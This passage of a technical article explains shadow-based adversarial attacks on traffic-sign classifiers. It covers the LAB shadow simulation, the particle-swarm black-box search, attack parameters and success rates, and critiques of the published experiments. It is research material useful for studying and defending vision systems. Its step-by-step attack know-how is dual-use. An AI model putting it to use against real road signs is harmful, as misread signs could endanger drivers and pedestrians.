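# Shadows as Adversarial Attacks on Machine Vision

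## Sign recognition, adversarial examples and physical attacks

A shadow attack makes a computer vision system misread an object by casting a shadow of a chosen shape on it. Road signs are the usual target. In *Shadows can be Dangerous*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2022) shaded part of a US speed limit 25 sign in daylight without touching it, and filmed the sign with a camera moving towards it. To a person, it looked like an ordinary 25 sign partly in shade. The neural network they tested misread the sign in every frame of the video, nearly always as speed limit 35.

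### From camera frame to sign label

Software usually reads a road sign in two stages. First, a sign detector searches the whole camera frame and draws a box around each sign it finds. The software then crops each box, resizes the crop to a fixed number of pixels and passes it to a sign classifier, a model that identifies the sign. Some detectors also identify the signs, which combines the two stages.

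Resizing an image discards much of its detail. In the experiments Lovisotto, Turner and colleagues (2020) report in *SLAP*, the sign classifiers took images of 32 by 32 pixels, or about a thousand pixels for an entire sign, while the detectors took frames of 416 by 416. A car's other sensors cannot correct a misread sign. Pavlitska, Lambing and Zöllner (2023) point out in their survey, *Adversarial Attacks on Traffic Sign Recognition*, that sign reading depends on the camera alone and that lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses, does not help.

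For a picture $x$, a classifier assigns a confidence score $f_i(x)$ to each type of sign $i$ it can recognize. The scores usually add up to one, and the program takes the sign type with the highest score as the answer.

The scores also show how close the classifier is to a wrong answer. In *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017) put graffiti-like stickers on a stop sign and photographed it from several distances. From 5 feet, straight on, the classifier gave 0.40 to "stop" and 0.27 to "speed limit 45", so its answer was still right. From 10 feet, it gave 0.48 to "speed limit 45" and 0.23 to "stop". An attacker who can read the scores can therefore tell that a change is working before the answer changes.

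One wrong answer may do little harm, because a car photographs a sign many times as it passes. Eykholt and colleagues expected a car to classify a sign once every few frames and take a majority vote. Experiments on physical signs therefore mostly report a success rate, which is the share of many pictures or video frames that the model gets wrong.

### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input deliberately altered so that a model gets it wrong while a person still gets it right. Christian Szegedy and colleagues described the first ones in 2013. They changed the pixels of digital images so slightly that people could hardly see the difference, but the network's answer changed completely.

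For this digital kind there is a standard formal definition. Yan and Yin (2025), in *Adversarial Examples in Environment Perception for Automated Driving*, write it as a search for a picture $\tilde{x}$ that the model gets wrong, subject to

$$\|\tilde{x} - x_0\|_p \le \epsilon$$

where $x_0$ is the original picture and $\epsilon$ is a budget for the total change. Under the most common way of measuring the change, no pixel may move by more than $\epsilon$. The simplest method of spending the budget is the fast gradient sign method:

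$$x' = x + \epsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla g(x))$$

Here $g$ measures the model's error, and its gradient $\nabla g(x)$ shows whether making each pixel brighter or darker would increase that error. The method changes every pixel by $\epsilon$ in the direction that increases the error. Each change is tiny, but the effects of thousands of them add up.

A shadow exceeds this kind of perturbation budget because it changes a large block of pixels by a large amount, and anyone can see it. It still counts as an adversarial example because people still read the sign correctly.

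Computing the gradient requires the model's internal weights, and an attack that uses them is called a white-box attack. In a black-box attack, the attacker sees only the model's outputs. The attacker sends an image, checks the output, alters the image and tries again; each image sent is one query. Yan and Yin divide black-box attacks by whether the model returns all its confidence scores or only the final label. A third approach is to build the adversarial example on a model the attacker owns and hope that it also works on the target model. The shadow attack of Zhong and colleagues is a black-box attack that uses the confidence scores.

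An untargeted attack on a stop sign succeeds if the classifier outputs any label other than "stop", while a targeted attack must produce the wrong label the attacker chose, such as "speed limit 45". Targeted attacks are harder, but they are a greater threat to a system that votes over frames because the wrong votes all go to the same sign.

Untargeted success is also easy to overcount, because a classifier gets some unaltered pictures wrong anyway, and a bad angle alone can cause an error. Eykholt and colleagues therefore photographed a clean sign from each position too, and counted a success only where the classifier had read the clean sign correctly.

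### LISA, GTSRB and two small networks

Most research on misread signs uses two collections of photographs. UC San Diego's *LISA Traffic Sign Dataset*, described in a 2012 paper, contains 7,855 labelled signs of 47 US types, taken from 6,610 video frames. Some frames are in greyscale, and the smallest signs measure 6 by 6 pixels. The German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark (GTSRB) began as a competition in 2011. The Institut für Neuroinformatik in Bochum assembled more than 50,000 pictures for it, each showing one sign, in 43 classes.

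Sign classification was close to solved years ago, judging by GTSRB scores on photographs that nobody had tampered with. The Institut für Neuroinformatik lists results of 99.71% correct for the best network and 98.84% for people.

Eykholt and colleagues built the two networks that later attackers used as standard targets. LISA-CNN has three convolutional layers, which scan the picture for small local patterns, and one further layer that turns the patterns into scores. They trained it on only the 17 most common LISA signs, because the rarer ones had too few examples, and it reached 91% accuracy. GTSRB-CNN follows a somewhat more elaborate published design that detects patterns at several scales, and reached 95.7%. The team had no German stop sign to experiment on, so they replaced the German stop signs in its data with American ones from LISA.

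They published the code, and other groups adopted it. Zhong and colleagues used the same two designs in 2022 and reported accuracies of 99.63% and 99.00% on unaltered signs. These differ from the 2017 figures, so "LISA-CNN" and "GTSRB-CNN" each refer to a design, and two papers attacking "LISA-CNN" may have attacked different sets of weights.

Both networks were already dated when the first shadow results appeared. Pavlitska and colleagues describe a move towards larger classifiers and towards detectors tested on TT100K, a Chinese dataset of about 100,000 images. But in 2023 they found that most published attacks were still on classifiers, with LISA and GTSRB as the usual test data.

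### Stickers

Adding pixel noise requires access to the image file, which a roadside attacker does not have. In 2016 Alexey Kurakin and colleagues printed digital adversarial examples on paper, photographed the printouts with a phone, and found that a classifier still got them wrong. Those printouts were flat and seen from close by, but Eykholt and colleagues listed several difficulties with attacking a real sign. The sign's distance and angle to the camera change constantly as the car moves, and the camera's sensor does not pick up very faint changes. Digital attacks also alter the background of the image, which an attacker cannot do on a street, and printers cannot reproduce every colour.

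Their solution was to search for one pattern that works across many views. They photographed signs under varied conditions, added artificially altered copies, and looked for the pattern $\delta$ that minimises

$$\lambda \|M \cdot \delta\|_p + \mathrm{NPS} + \mathbb{E}_{x_i}\left[J\big(f(x_i + T_i(M \cdot \delta)),\, y^*\big)\right]$$

The mask $M$ confines the pattern to a few patches on the sign, and the first term keeps the change small. NPS penalises colours that a printer cannot produce. In the last term, $T_i$ fits the pattern to the view $x_i$, and $J$ measures how far the classifier's output $f$ is from the wrong answer $y^*$ that the attacker wants. $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over all the views, so a pattern that works from only one spot scores badly.

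The attack consisted of a few black and white stickers on a real stop sign. LISA-CNN classified the sign as "speed limit 45" from all 15 of the stationary positions tested, and in 84.8% of the frames filmed from a car driving at up to 20 miles per hour. GTSRB-CNN classified it as "speed limit 80" in 80% of the pictures taken from stationary positions and 87.5% of the frames from the car.

These figures depend on careful cropping, which the team did by hand. When they cropped partly at random, as an imperfect detector might, the targeted success rate fell to about 70% for LISA-CNN and 60% for GTSRB-CNN, though the classifiers still gave some wrong answer at least 90% of the time.

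Researchers briefly disagreed about whether stickers could also fool a detector. According to Pavlitska and colleagues, Jiajun Lu and others tested the 2017 stop signs on two general-purpose detectors, found that both still recognised them, and concluded that standard detectors were not yet vulnerable. Lu's group then fooled a detector, but needed large, obvious markings to do it.

Stickers have practical drawbacks for an attacker, because somebody has to reach the sign to attach them and they then stay there. Lovisotto and colleagues observe that a sign missed by every passing car has much the same effect as one that has been taken down. People will notice that cars have stopped obeying it.

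### Projectors and lasers

Attacks that use light avoid both problems, because they work from a distance and the attacker can switch the light off. Lovisotto and colleagues used an office projector to shine a calculated pattern onto a stop sign. Projected light adds to the sign's own colour, so most patterns on a red sign come out as shades of red. They therefore measured which colours the camera recorded when they projected onto the sign, and searched only for patterns made of those colours.

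In dim light the attack almost always worked. The table gives the share of video frames in which each classifier failed to recognise the stop sign, by ambient light level in lux. An office has about 500 lux.

| Surrounding light (lux) | GTSRB-CNN | LISA-CNN |
|---|---|---|
| 120 | 99.96% | 100.00% |
| 180 | 90.53% | 99.95% |
| 300 | 56.51% | 99.81% |
| 440 | 56.34% | 98.44% |
| 600 | 12.79% | 69.05% |

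A sunny day is about 18,000 lux, thirty times the brightest setting in the table. The team tried the attack on a private road from a moving car shortly before sunset, at about 120 lux, and both classifiers missed the sign in every frame.

The success of a projector attack depends on the surface as well as the daylight. Gnanasambandam, Sherman and Chan (2021), in *Optical Adversarial Attack*, modelled how a projector's light mixes with the colours of an object, and used the model to attack four household objects 16 times each. Of the 64 attacks, 31 produced the intended wrong answer, including all 16 on a cardigan but only 3 on a teddy bear. A projector can do little to change how shiny surfaces and strongly saturated colours appear to the camera. The team also got a classifier to read a metal stop sign outdoors as a speed limit of 30. They concluded that such an attack could not go unnoticed,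 because any pattern strong enough to survive the optics would also be visible.

An attack with a laser needs no calculated picture. *Adversarial Laser Beam*, a 2021 paper by Duan, Mao and colleagues, describes a beam by a few numbers, such as its colour, angle and width, and searches for values that make a general image classifier fail. Simulated beams succeeded on 95.1% of 1,000 photographs. Real laser pointers succeeded 100% of the time indoors, on three objects against a black background, and 77.43% of the time outdoors, on a stop sign. The beam is plainly visible, but it only has to be there at the instant the camera takes its picture. The paper presents the attack as a threat in poor light and at night, conditions that earlier work had mostly ignored.

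### The case for shadows

Projector attacks fail in bright daylight, when most people drive. Zhong and colleagues argued that shadows suit these conditions, since a brighter sun makes a shadow darker by comparison. Like a projector, a shadow requires no contact with the sign. Unlike a projected pattern or a green laser line, it is something drivers see on signs every day, from trees, poles and other signs, and have no reason to think about. Later researchers also used reflected sunlight. The claim that people would overlook the shadow is plausible, but it is based only on how familiar shadows are. The experiments measured how classifiers responded and did not test whether passers-by noticed the shadows.

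Engineers had long known that shade causes trouble for machine vision. In *Man vs. Computer*, Stallkamp, Schlipsing and colleagues (2012) put changes in illumination first among the things that make road signs hard to recognise, ahead of weather and partial obstruction. Other researchers had been writing software to remove shadows from photographs since at least 2006, partly to reduce errors in later processing. All of this work treated shadows as accidental rather than deliberate.

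The survey by Pavlitska and colleagues lists two attacks from before 2022 that used shadow-like marks: one from 2019 that put grey marks on speed limit signs, and one from 2021 that produced blotches. Both altered the sign itself, whereas Zhong and colleagues cast a shadow on an unaltered sign by blocking some of its light.

Shadows give an attacker less control than stickers or projectors do. A sticker can be any colour a printer can produce, and a projector can draw a detailed pattern, but a shadow can only darken the part of the sign it falls on. Zhong and colleagues found this too restrictive to aim for a specific wrong answer, so their attack is untargeted.

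## How a shadow is simulated in an image

Zhong and colleagues searched for harmful shadows by testing them on a photograph, which takes far less time than holding objects in front of a sign and watching how the classifier's scores change. This method works only if darkening pixels in software has much the same effect as blocking the sun.

### Light, surfaces and shade

The brightness of a point in a photograph depends on how much light reaches the surface there and how much of it the surface reflects. Researchers who remove shadows from photographs often write this as a multiplication, following Edwin Land's Retinex theory of colour vision. Guo, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Single-Image Shadow Removal Using Deep Learning*, give one equation for a lit surface and one for the same surface in shade:

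$$I_{\text{lit}} = L \cdot R \qquad\qquad I_{\text{shadow}} = A \cdot L \cdot R$$

$I$ is the image, $L$ is the illumination, and $R$ is the reflectance, the fraction of light that the surface reflects (high for white paint, low for black). $A$ is the fraction of the illumination that remains at each pixel. It equals 1 where no shadow falls and is smaller in deeper shadow. $R$ is the same in both equations because a shadow does not change the surface.

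Outdoors, $A$ stays above zero because the sky and nearby surfaces also give off light. Le and Samaras (2020), in *Physics-based Shadow Image Decomposition for Shadow Removal*, split the illumination into direct light $L_d$ from the sun and ambient light $L_a$ from everywhere else. The occluder, the object that casts the shadow, blocks all of the direct light and some of the ambient light:

$$I_{\text{lit}} = (L_d + L_a) \cdot R \qquad\qquad I_{\text{shadow}} = a \cdot L_a \cdot R$$

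Here $a$ is the share of the ambient light that still arrives. Dividing the second equation by the first gives $A = a L_a / (L_d + L_a)$. Under a clear sky the sun supplies most of the light, so $A$ is small and the shadow is dark. Thick cloud leaves hardly any direct light to block, so the shadow is faint.

### Darkening pixels in LAB

A photograph does not record illumination and reflectance separately, and Zhong and colleagues considered the exact relation between lit and shaded pixel values unclear. They simplified it by assuming that a shadow changes a pixel's lightness but not its colour.

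Shadows are awkward to simulate in ordinary RGB images because a shadow changes the red, green and blue values all at once. LAB, another way of storing colour, has one channel for lightness (L) and two for colour, A (green to red) and B (blue to yellow). From here on, L and A refer to these channels, not to the Retinex quantities.

The simulation has five steps:

1. Convert the photograph from RGB to LAB.
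2. Choose a polygon $\mathcal{P}$ by its corner points. Zhong and colleagues normally used a triangle, and an automatic search picked the corners.
3. Keep only the part of the polygon that lies on the sign. A mask $\mathcal{M}$ marks which pixels belong to the sign.
4. Multiply L by a number $k$ at every pixel in that part.
5. Convert the result back to RGB.

For the pixel in row $i$ and column $j$, the rule is

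$$(L, A, B)_{ij} \;\rightarrow\; \begin{cases} (kL,\, A,\, B)_{ij} & \text{if } (i,j) \in \mathcal{P} \cap \mathcal{M} \\ (L,\, A,\, B)_{ij} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The shadow coefficient $k$ is the lightness of a shaded surface divided by its lightness in full light. A lower $k$ means a darker shadow, and $k = 1$ means no shadow.

*Time Traveling to Defend Against Adversarial Example Attacks in Image Classification* (2024) applies the shadow attack to Street View pictures and lists the need to define a mask for each image as a limitation of the method.

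### Choosing k

To find a realistic value of $k$, Zhong and colleagues compared pixel values inside and outside the shadows in 400 images from the SBU Shadow dataset, which was made for training shadow detectors. On average, L in the shade was 0.43 times its value in the light. The ratios for A and B were 0.99 and 0.90, with standard deviations of 0.05 and 0.07. The team took the two colour ratios as confirmation that shadows mostly affect lightness. They also tried the YUV and HSL colour spaces and found that LAB fitted best.

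The figure of 0.43 for $k$ is an average over very different scenes. Zhong and colleagues list light sources, scene layout, object material and camera quality among the factors that change $k$. Le and Samaras's formula explains some of this variation, because haze changes the balance between direct and ambient light, and a large occluder hides more of the sky than a small one. Zhong and colleagues therefore repeated their digital tests with values of $k$ from 0.20 to 0.70. Their procedure for attacking a particular sign starts with casting any shadow on it and measuring $k$ there.

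A worked example shows how dark a shadow with $k = 0.43$ is. Take a pale grey patch with L = 80 on a scale from 0 to 100. In the simulated shadow its lightness becomes

$$0.43 \times 80 = 34.4$$

In RGB terms, a grey of 198 in each channel turns into a grey of 81. The drop in actual light is larger than 0.43 suggests, because L follows human perception, which compresses differences in brightness. The documentation of OpenCV, a widely used image-processing library, gives the conversion for all but the darkest pixels as

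$$L = 116\,Y^{1/3} - 16$$

where $Y$ is the amount of light relative to white. Solving for $Y$ gives 0.567 before the shadow and 0.082 after it, so the shaded patch reflects about a seventh as much light as before.

The same conversion implies that no single $k$ is exactly right, even for one sign. Suppose the sign also has black lettering with L = 20, and the shadow again cuts the light to a seventh. The lettering should drop to an L of about 4, but multiplying by 0.43 gives 8.6. The simulated shadow therefore leaves slightly less contrast between the lettering and the background than a real shadow should. The error is a few points of lightness, probably less than the error from guessing $k$ for an unfamiliar scene.

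### Two scales for lightness

L has two common scales, which makes figures from different papers easy to misread. The OpenCV formula gives values from 0 to 100, but for 8-bit images the library rescales them to 0 to 255. On the larger scale, the pale grey patch has an L of 204 in the light and 88 in the shade. Multiplying L by $k$ has the same effect on both scales, but applying a fixed threshold or increase does not.

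Zhong and colleagues discarded photographs in which the sign's average L was below 120, to exclude signs that were already dark or in shadow. They must have used the 0 to 255 scale, where 120 corresponds to 47 out of 100, because on the 0 to 100 scale they would have discarded every photograph. Wang, Mayor and colleagues (2022), in *Shadows Aren't So Dangerous After All*, mix the two scales. They reuse the threshold of 120, but their formula for the largest possible pixel change contains the term $100\,|k-1|$, which belongs to the 0 to 100 scale. They also call 0.43 the median of the SBU values, while Zhong and colleagues call it the mean.

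Hsiao, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Natural Light Can Also be Dangerous*, sort sign photographs into day (average L above 60) and night (between 10 and 30), which suggests a 0 to 100 scale. The scale matters most in *On the Vulnerability of Lane Detectors to Physical Shadow Attack* (2026), because the simulation brightens a strip of road by adding 25 to L instead of multiplying it. The paper uses L\*, the usual symbol for the 0 to 100 scale. On a 0 to 255 scale, adding 25 would have less than half the effect.

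### Colour in the shade

Zhong and colleagues cite Le and Samaras for the assumption that shadows affect only illumination. But illumination also has a colour, which the L channel does not capture. Le and Samaras convert shaded pixels to lit ones with a separate multiplier and constant for each of red, green and blue, so the colour can shift in their model.

Outdoors, a shadow usually shifts colours towards blue. In *Learning from Synthetic Shadows for Shadow Detection and Removal*, Inoue and Yamasaki (2021) examined pairs of photographs taken with and without a shadow, and fitted a straight line to the pixel values in each colour channel. Red often darkened the most in the shade and blue the least, which they suggest is because a blue sky supplies the ambient light.

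The SBU measurements fit this better than they first appear to. In 8-bit images, OpenCV adds 128 to A and B to avoid negative numbers, so a neutral grey has 128 in both channels. If Zhong and colleagues took their colour ratios from such images, as their threshold for L suggests, this offset would keep the ratios near 1 for any surface without a strong colour. A ratio of 0.90 for B would then be a sizeable change, moving a neutral grey's B value from 128 to 115, or 13 steps towards blue.

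Inoue and Yamasaki built the colour shift into a simulator of their own, SynShadow, which produces training images for shadow-removal networks. It computes a fully shaded version of each pixel as

$$x^{\text{dark}}_c = s\,(x_c - l_c)$$

where $x_c$ is the lit value in colour channel $c$, $s$ is a slope shared by all three channels, and $l_c$ is an amount subtracted from that channel, usually largest for red and smallest for blue. With settings in the middle of their ranges, the pale grey of 198 becomes roughly 88 in red, 95 in green and 102 in blue, a bluish grey. The LAB method at $k = 0.43$ gives 81 in all three.

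The simulation also makes the shaded part of a strongly coloured sign, such as a stop sign, too vivid. If a shadow cuts light of every colour to a seventh, the LAB formulas imply that A and B, measured from neutral, should shrink to about half. On a red patch with A = 40, A should drop to 21, but the simulation leaves it at 40. This error hardly matters on a black and white sign such as the US speed limit 25 sign, which Zhong and colleagues used for their outdoor test. The test's success is therefore little evidence of how well the simulation handles red.

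Hsiao and colleagues tried to imitate a patch of light on a real sign by changing only L, but the result lacked the change in saturation on the red parts and the reflections on the black parts. They concluded that the effect depends on the object, and trained a network to reproduce it using pictures of signs with and without added light. Their comparison does not measure the error for shadows, but a simulated shadow could be similarly inaccurate on shiny paint, where a real shadow can remove a reflection.

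### Edges

The polygon in the LAB method has a perfectly sharp edge, while a real shadow has a dark core, the umbra, surrounded by a penumbra where the occluder hides only part of the light source. Guo and colleagues note that the softness of the edge depends on the type of light and the occluder's distance from the surface.

The size of this error depends on the sun's apparent width, which is about half a degree. The shadow edge of an object one metre from a sign blurs over roughly 1 centimetre, and that of a tree ten metres away blurs over about 9 centimetres. When the image of a sign 60 centimetres wide is shrunk to 32 pixels across, each pixel covers nearly 2 centimetres. A sharp edge is therefore a fair approximation for a nearby object but a poor one for a distant tree.

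SynShadow handles soft edges with a matte, a greyscale map $m$ that is 1 in the umbra, 0 in full light and somewhere in between in the penumbra. The final pixel is a blend:

$$x^{\text{shadow}} = (1 - m)\,x^{\text{lit}} + m\,x^{\text{dark}}$$

Inoue and Yamasaki rendered 10,000 such mattes from three-dimensional models and combined them with about 1,800 background photographs.

Later work on shadow attacks adopted less of this realism. In *Attention-Aware Temporal Adversarial Shadows on Traffic Sign Sequences* (2025), MohajerAnsari, Salarpour and colleagues still darken only the L channel. They multiply it by $k = 1 - \alpha$, where $\alpha$ is the shadow's opacity. Their opacities run from 0.1 to 0.7, so $k$ runs from 0.9 down to 0.3. They then blur the shadow's edge, add motion blur and rescale the brightness of the whole picture.

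They also apply one shadow to a sequence of 30 pictures of a sign, as a car would see it on approach, and enlarge the shadow from picture to picture, for example from 0.6 times its full size to full size. This is hard to justify physically, because they had already cropped and resized every picture so that the sign filled it. A stationary shadow would cover the same part of the sign in each crop, but their shadow spreads across the sign as the car approaches.

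### Cameras and extra lamps

The simulation leaves pixels outside the polygon unchanged. A real camera may set its exposure by the brightness of the whole scene, so a large shadow can make it brighten everything, including the parts still in sunlight. A shadow on a small sign in a wide view should have little effect on the exposure, but one across the road could have much more. The experiments in *On the Vulnerability of Lane Detectors to Physical Shadow Attack* used automatic exposure but did not test how exposure settings affect the results.

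Cameras also apply a tone curve, which changes how the amount of light maps to pixel values. Kornia, another image-processing library, first undoes the standard curve for RGB images when converting to CIE Lab, according to its documentation. If the camera used a different curve, the calculated lightness will be slightly off, and the same physical shadow will give a different $k$ on another camera. Measuring $k$ on the target sign corrects for this only if the attacker's camera processes images the same way the car's does.

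A single polygon with a single $k$ also cannot represent the shadows on a sign lit by several lamps. Each lamp produces its own shadow, which the other lamps partly light, so the sign has overlapping patches of different darkness. Zhong and colleagues report that their attack has difficulty producing effective shadows under several light sources, so simulating such scenes better would probably help an attacker little.

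## How the attack searches for a shadow that causes an error

To test a simulated shadow, an attacker sends the shaded photograph to the classifier and reads the scores. The remaining problem is which triangle to try. Zhong and colleagues wrote it as a minimisation over six numbers, the row and column of each corner:

$$\min_{\mathcal{V}} \; f_{\text{true}}\big(\mathcal{S}(x, \mathcal{P}_{\mathcal{V}}, \mathcal{M}, k)\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \tilde{y} \neq y_{\text{true}}$$

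The set $\mathcal{V}$ contains the triangle's three corners. The LAB procedure $\mathcal{S}$ darkens the part of the triangle $\mathcal{P}_{\mathcal{V}}$ that lies on the sign. The classifier's score for the correct label $y_{\text{true}}$ is $f_{\text{true}}$, and the label the classifier outputs is $\tilde{y}$. The attacker fixes $k$ beforehand, so only the corners vary.

The network can still choose the correct label when that label's score is low. The scores add up to one, so the network always chooses the correct label when its score is above one half. With 16 sign types, the network cannot choose the correct label once its score falls below one sixteenth. Between those values, the answer depends on how the remaining score is divided among the other labels.

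A 32 by 32 picture has about 178 million possible triangles with corners on whole pixels. An attacker who has to query the model with each one cannot try them all, and needs a method that uses the scores of earlier triangles to choose later ones.

### Why estimated gradients failed

A white-box attacker would compute the gradient and follow it downhill. In a black-box attack, a common substitute is zeroth order optimisation (ZOO), which Pin-Yu Chen and colleagues introduced in 2017. It estimates the slope by moving one coordinate slightly each way and comparing the scores:

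$$\hat{g}_i = \frac{f(v + h e_i) - f(v - h e_i)}{2h}$$

Here $v$ is the list of six coordinates, $e_i$ selects one of them, and $h$ is a small step. Each estimate takes two queries, so a full gradient for one triangle needs twelve.

Zhong and colleagues tried ZOO and found that the estimates either vanished or exploded. They suggest this is probably because the corners have whole-pixel coordinates and a pixel is either inside the triangle or outside it. Suppose $h$ is 0.0001 of a pixel. Moving a corner that far nearly always leaves the same pixels inside the triangle, so the two scores are identical and the estimated slope is zero. Occasionally an edge passes over the centre of a pixel, and the whole pixel darkens at once. If that changes the score by 0.01, the formula gives a slope of 50 per pixel, although a score can never change by more than 1.

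Estimated gradients do work for some light attacks. Hsiao and colleagues used ZOO to find patterns of sunlight and lamplight that misled sign classifiers. This may have worked because they simulated the light with a trained network, whose output can change gradually. A shadow simulation with soft edges would probably also give usable gradients, because each pixel would darken gradually as the edge approached.

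### Particle swarm optimisation

Zhong and colleagues switched to particle swarm optimisation, a method that James Kennedy and Russell Eberhart published in 1995 and modelled on flocks of birds looking for food. It compares scores without estimating any slope. Here each "particle" is one candidate triangle, stored as six coordinates, together with a velocity for each coordinate. The search runs as follows:

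1. Create a set of particles with random corners and velocities.
2. Draw each triangle on the photograph, send the result to the classifier and record the score for the correct label.
3. For each particle, store the lowest-scoring triangle it has produced so far. Also store the lowest-scoring triangle from the whole swarm.
4. Move every particle partly towards its own best triangle and partly towards the swarm's best.
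5. Repeat from step 2 until the classifier outputs a wrong label or the search reaches a set number of rounds.

In the standard form of the method, two equations carry out step 4:

$$v_i \leftarrow W v_i + C_1 r_1 (p_i - x_i) + C_2 r_2 (g - x_i)$$

$$x_i \leftarrow x_i + v_i$$

For particle $i$, $x_i$ is the current triangle, $v_i$ is its velocity, $p_i$ is the best triangle the particle has found, and $g$ is the best the whole swarm has found. The inertia weight $W$ sets how much of the old velocity remains. $C_1$ and $C_2$ set how strongly the particle is pulled toward $p_i$ and $g$. The random numbers $r_1$ and $r_2$ lie between 0 and 1 and are redrawn at each update so that particles do not all take the same path.

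Zhong and colleagues describe the method in words but don't give the number of particles or the constants. Wang, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *RFLA*, report all the settings for a related attack that uses reflected sunlight: 50 particles, at most 200 rounds, $W = 0.7298$ and pulls of 2.05. Their version has a third pull of the same form because they search over groups of shapes drawn on shared circles.

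One update shows how a corner moves. Take $W = 0.73$, $C_1 = C_2 = 2.05$, $r_1 = 0.2$ and $r_2 = 0.4$, which makes the two pulls 0.41 and 0.82. Suppose one corner of a triangle is at column 10, row 6, and its velocity is 2 columns to the right and 1 row up. The same corner is at (12, 8) in the particle's own best triangle and at (16, 11) in the swarm's best. With rows counted downwards, the new velocities are

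$$v_{\text{column}} = 0.73 \times 2 + 0.41 \times (12 - 10) + 0.82 \times (16 - 10) = 7.20$$

$$v_{\text{row}} = 0.73 \times (-1) + 0.41 \times (8 - 6) + 0.82 \times (11 - 6) = 4.19$$

The corner moves to (17.20, 10.19), or (17, 10) after rounding. This is one column past the swarm's best position, so the next query tests a new triangle. The other two corners move by the same rule. If the new triangle lowers the correct label's score from 0.70 to 0.41 and no earlier triangle scored lower, it becomes both the particle's best and the swarm's best. If another label now scores above 0.41, the search stops.

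The search therefore returns the first shadow that works, which may be far from the most effective one. It can also get stuck when all the particles gather around a triangle that lowers the score but not enough to cause an error. Zhong and colleagues therefore restart a failed search with a new random swarm, for up to five runs in total.

### Results on photographs

Zhong and colleagues attacked every picture in their LISA and GTSRB test sets at twelve values of $k$, where a lower $k$ means a darker shadow. They used only the 16 most common LISA sign types. The table shows results for seven of these values of $k$. The query counts are averages over successful attacks.

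| $k$ | LISA-CNN success | GTSRB-CNN success | LISA-CNN queries | GTSRB-CNN queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 100.00% | 97.37% | 26.6 | 98.3 |
| 0.30 | 99.73% | 95.14% | 38.4 | 112.8 |
| 0.40 | 99.05% | 91.36% | 83.4 | 128.4 |
| 0.43 | 98.23% | 90.47% | 91.2 | 126.8 |
| 0.50 | 96.04% | 87.15% | 137.0 | 155.9 |
| 0.60 | 88.81% | 80.36% | 195.9 | 232.0 |
| 0.70 | 72.71% | 66.73% | 293.4 | 343.4 |

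The shadow in the top row is extreme. By the lightness formula, a pale grey patch with L = 80 keeps less than 4% of its light at $k = 0.20$, compared with about 42% at $k = 0.70$. But even the weakest shadow in the table caused errors on roughly seven pictures in ten.

The attack needs very few queries compared with the 178 million possible triangles, so triangles that work must be common. The first round of a particle swarm is random guessing, and at $k = 0.20$ the attack on LISA-CNN needed only 27 queries on average. If the swarm had about 50 particles, as in *RFLA*, many of these attacks succeeded before any particle had moved. Zhong and colleagues do not report a comparison with purely random triangles, so it is unclear how much the swarm contributes at low $k$. The swarm probably matters more for pale shadows, which took hundreds of queries.

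The averages also leave out failed attacks, which take the most queries because they run every round of every restart. With the *RFLA* settings, one failed run would take 10,000 queries and five would take 50,000. A system that limits or monitors queries would detect those attacks far more easily than one that succeeds after 91 queries.

All the LISA percentages correspond to whole numbers of pictures out of 733, so the test set presumably had 733 pictures. If so, a success rate of 98.23% means that the attack failed on 13 of them. Two other experiments in the paper appear to repeat the same attack with the same settings, with 12 failures in one and 15 in the other. Differences of a few tenths of a percentage point between LISA results are therefore probably due to chance.

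The success rate is the number of errors divided by the number of pictures in the test set. Zhong and colleagues do not mention excluding pictures that the classifier misread without a shadow. Counting those pictures could have inflated the results only slightly, because the two networks misread 0.37% and 1.00% of unaltered signs.

It is harder to tell how removing dark pictures, those with an average L below 120 on the sign, affected the results. A shadow makes less difference to a sign that is already dark. On the 0 to 255 scale, $k = 0.43$ lowers a patch at 204 by 116 but a patch at 80 by only 46. Leaving out dark pictures may therefore have raised the success rate. But classifiers may be less accurate on dark pictures even without a shadow, which would make those pictures easier to attack. Zhong and colleagues do not report how many pictures they removed or the results for them. Their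 figures apply to well-lit signs, which are also the signs on which someone could cast a strong shadow.

*Shadows Aren't So Dangerous After All* does not provide an independent check of these results either, although Wang, Mayor and colleagues used the original attack code to test their own defences. Their figures for the undefended GTSRB-CNN match the original ones to the second decimal place at all twelve values of $k$, so they must have copied the originals. They also mistakenly list 126 queries at $k = 0.43$ for the network that Zhong and colleagues had retrained on shadowed signs. That figure belongs to the undefended network, and the attack needed 465 for the retrained one.

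### More corners and more restarts

Zhong and colleagues also varied the number of corners in the shadow and the number of runs allowed. They describe triangles and five runs as their normal settings.

| Setting | LISA-CNN success | GTSRB-CNN success |
|---|---|---|
| 3 corners | 97.95% | 90.80% |
| 5 corners | 98.91% | 93.72% |
| 7 corners | 99.45% | 96.83% |
| 9 corners | 99.59% | 97.59% |
| 1 run | 95.91% | 87.76% |
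| 5 runs | 98.36% | 90.74% |
| 10 runs | 98.50% | 91.76% |
| 50 runs | 99.05% | 92.81% |
| 100 runs | 99.18% | 93.22% |

Zhong and colleagues took the small gains after five runs as evidence that the search is effective. Some pictures also seem to be much harder to attack than others. One run failed on 12.24% of the GTSRB pictures. If every picture had the same chance of failure on each run, all five runs would fail on about 0.003% of them. The actual figure was 9.26% after five runs and 6.78% after 100.

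Adding corners to the shadow helped with these pictures far more than adding runs. Nine-sided shadows failed on only 2.41% of GTSRB signs, about a third of the failures that remained after 100 runs with triangles. This suggests that many of the resistant signs probably had few or no effective triangles at that darkness. Zhong and colleagues still preferred triangles because a many-sided shadow looks unnatural, takes more computation and is harder to produce in reality.

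Wang, Yao and colleagues point out that a search with more than three free corners also needs complicated rules to keep the shape sensible. They avoid this by placing the corners on a circle. Their search chooses a centre, a radius and one or more angles, and adds the point opposite each angle if the shape needs it. These shapes are less varied than free polygons, but their edges never cross.

### Searching for a shadow that works from many views

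A shadow that only just changes the answer on one photograph may fail when the camera moves. For attacks on real signs, Zhong and colleagues therefore replaced the single score with an average over altered copies of the picture:

$$\min_{\mathcal{V}} \; \mathbb{E}_{t \sim \mathcal{T}}\left[f_{\text{true}}(t(x_{\text{adv}}))\right] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \tilde{y} \neq y_{\text{true}}$$

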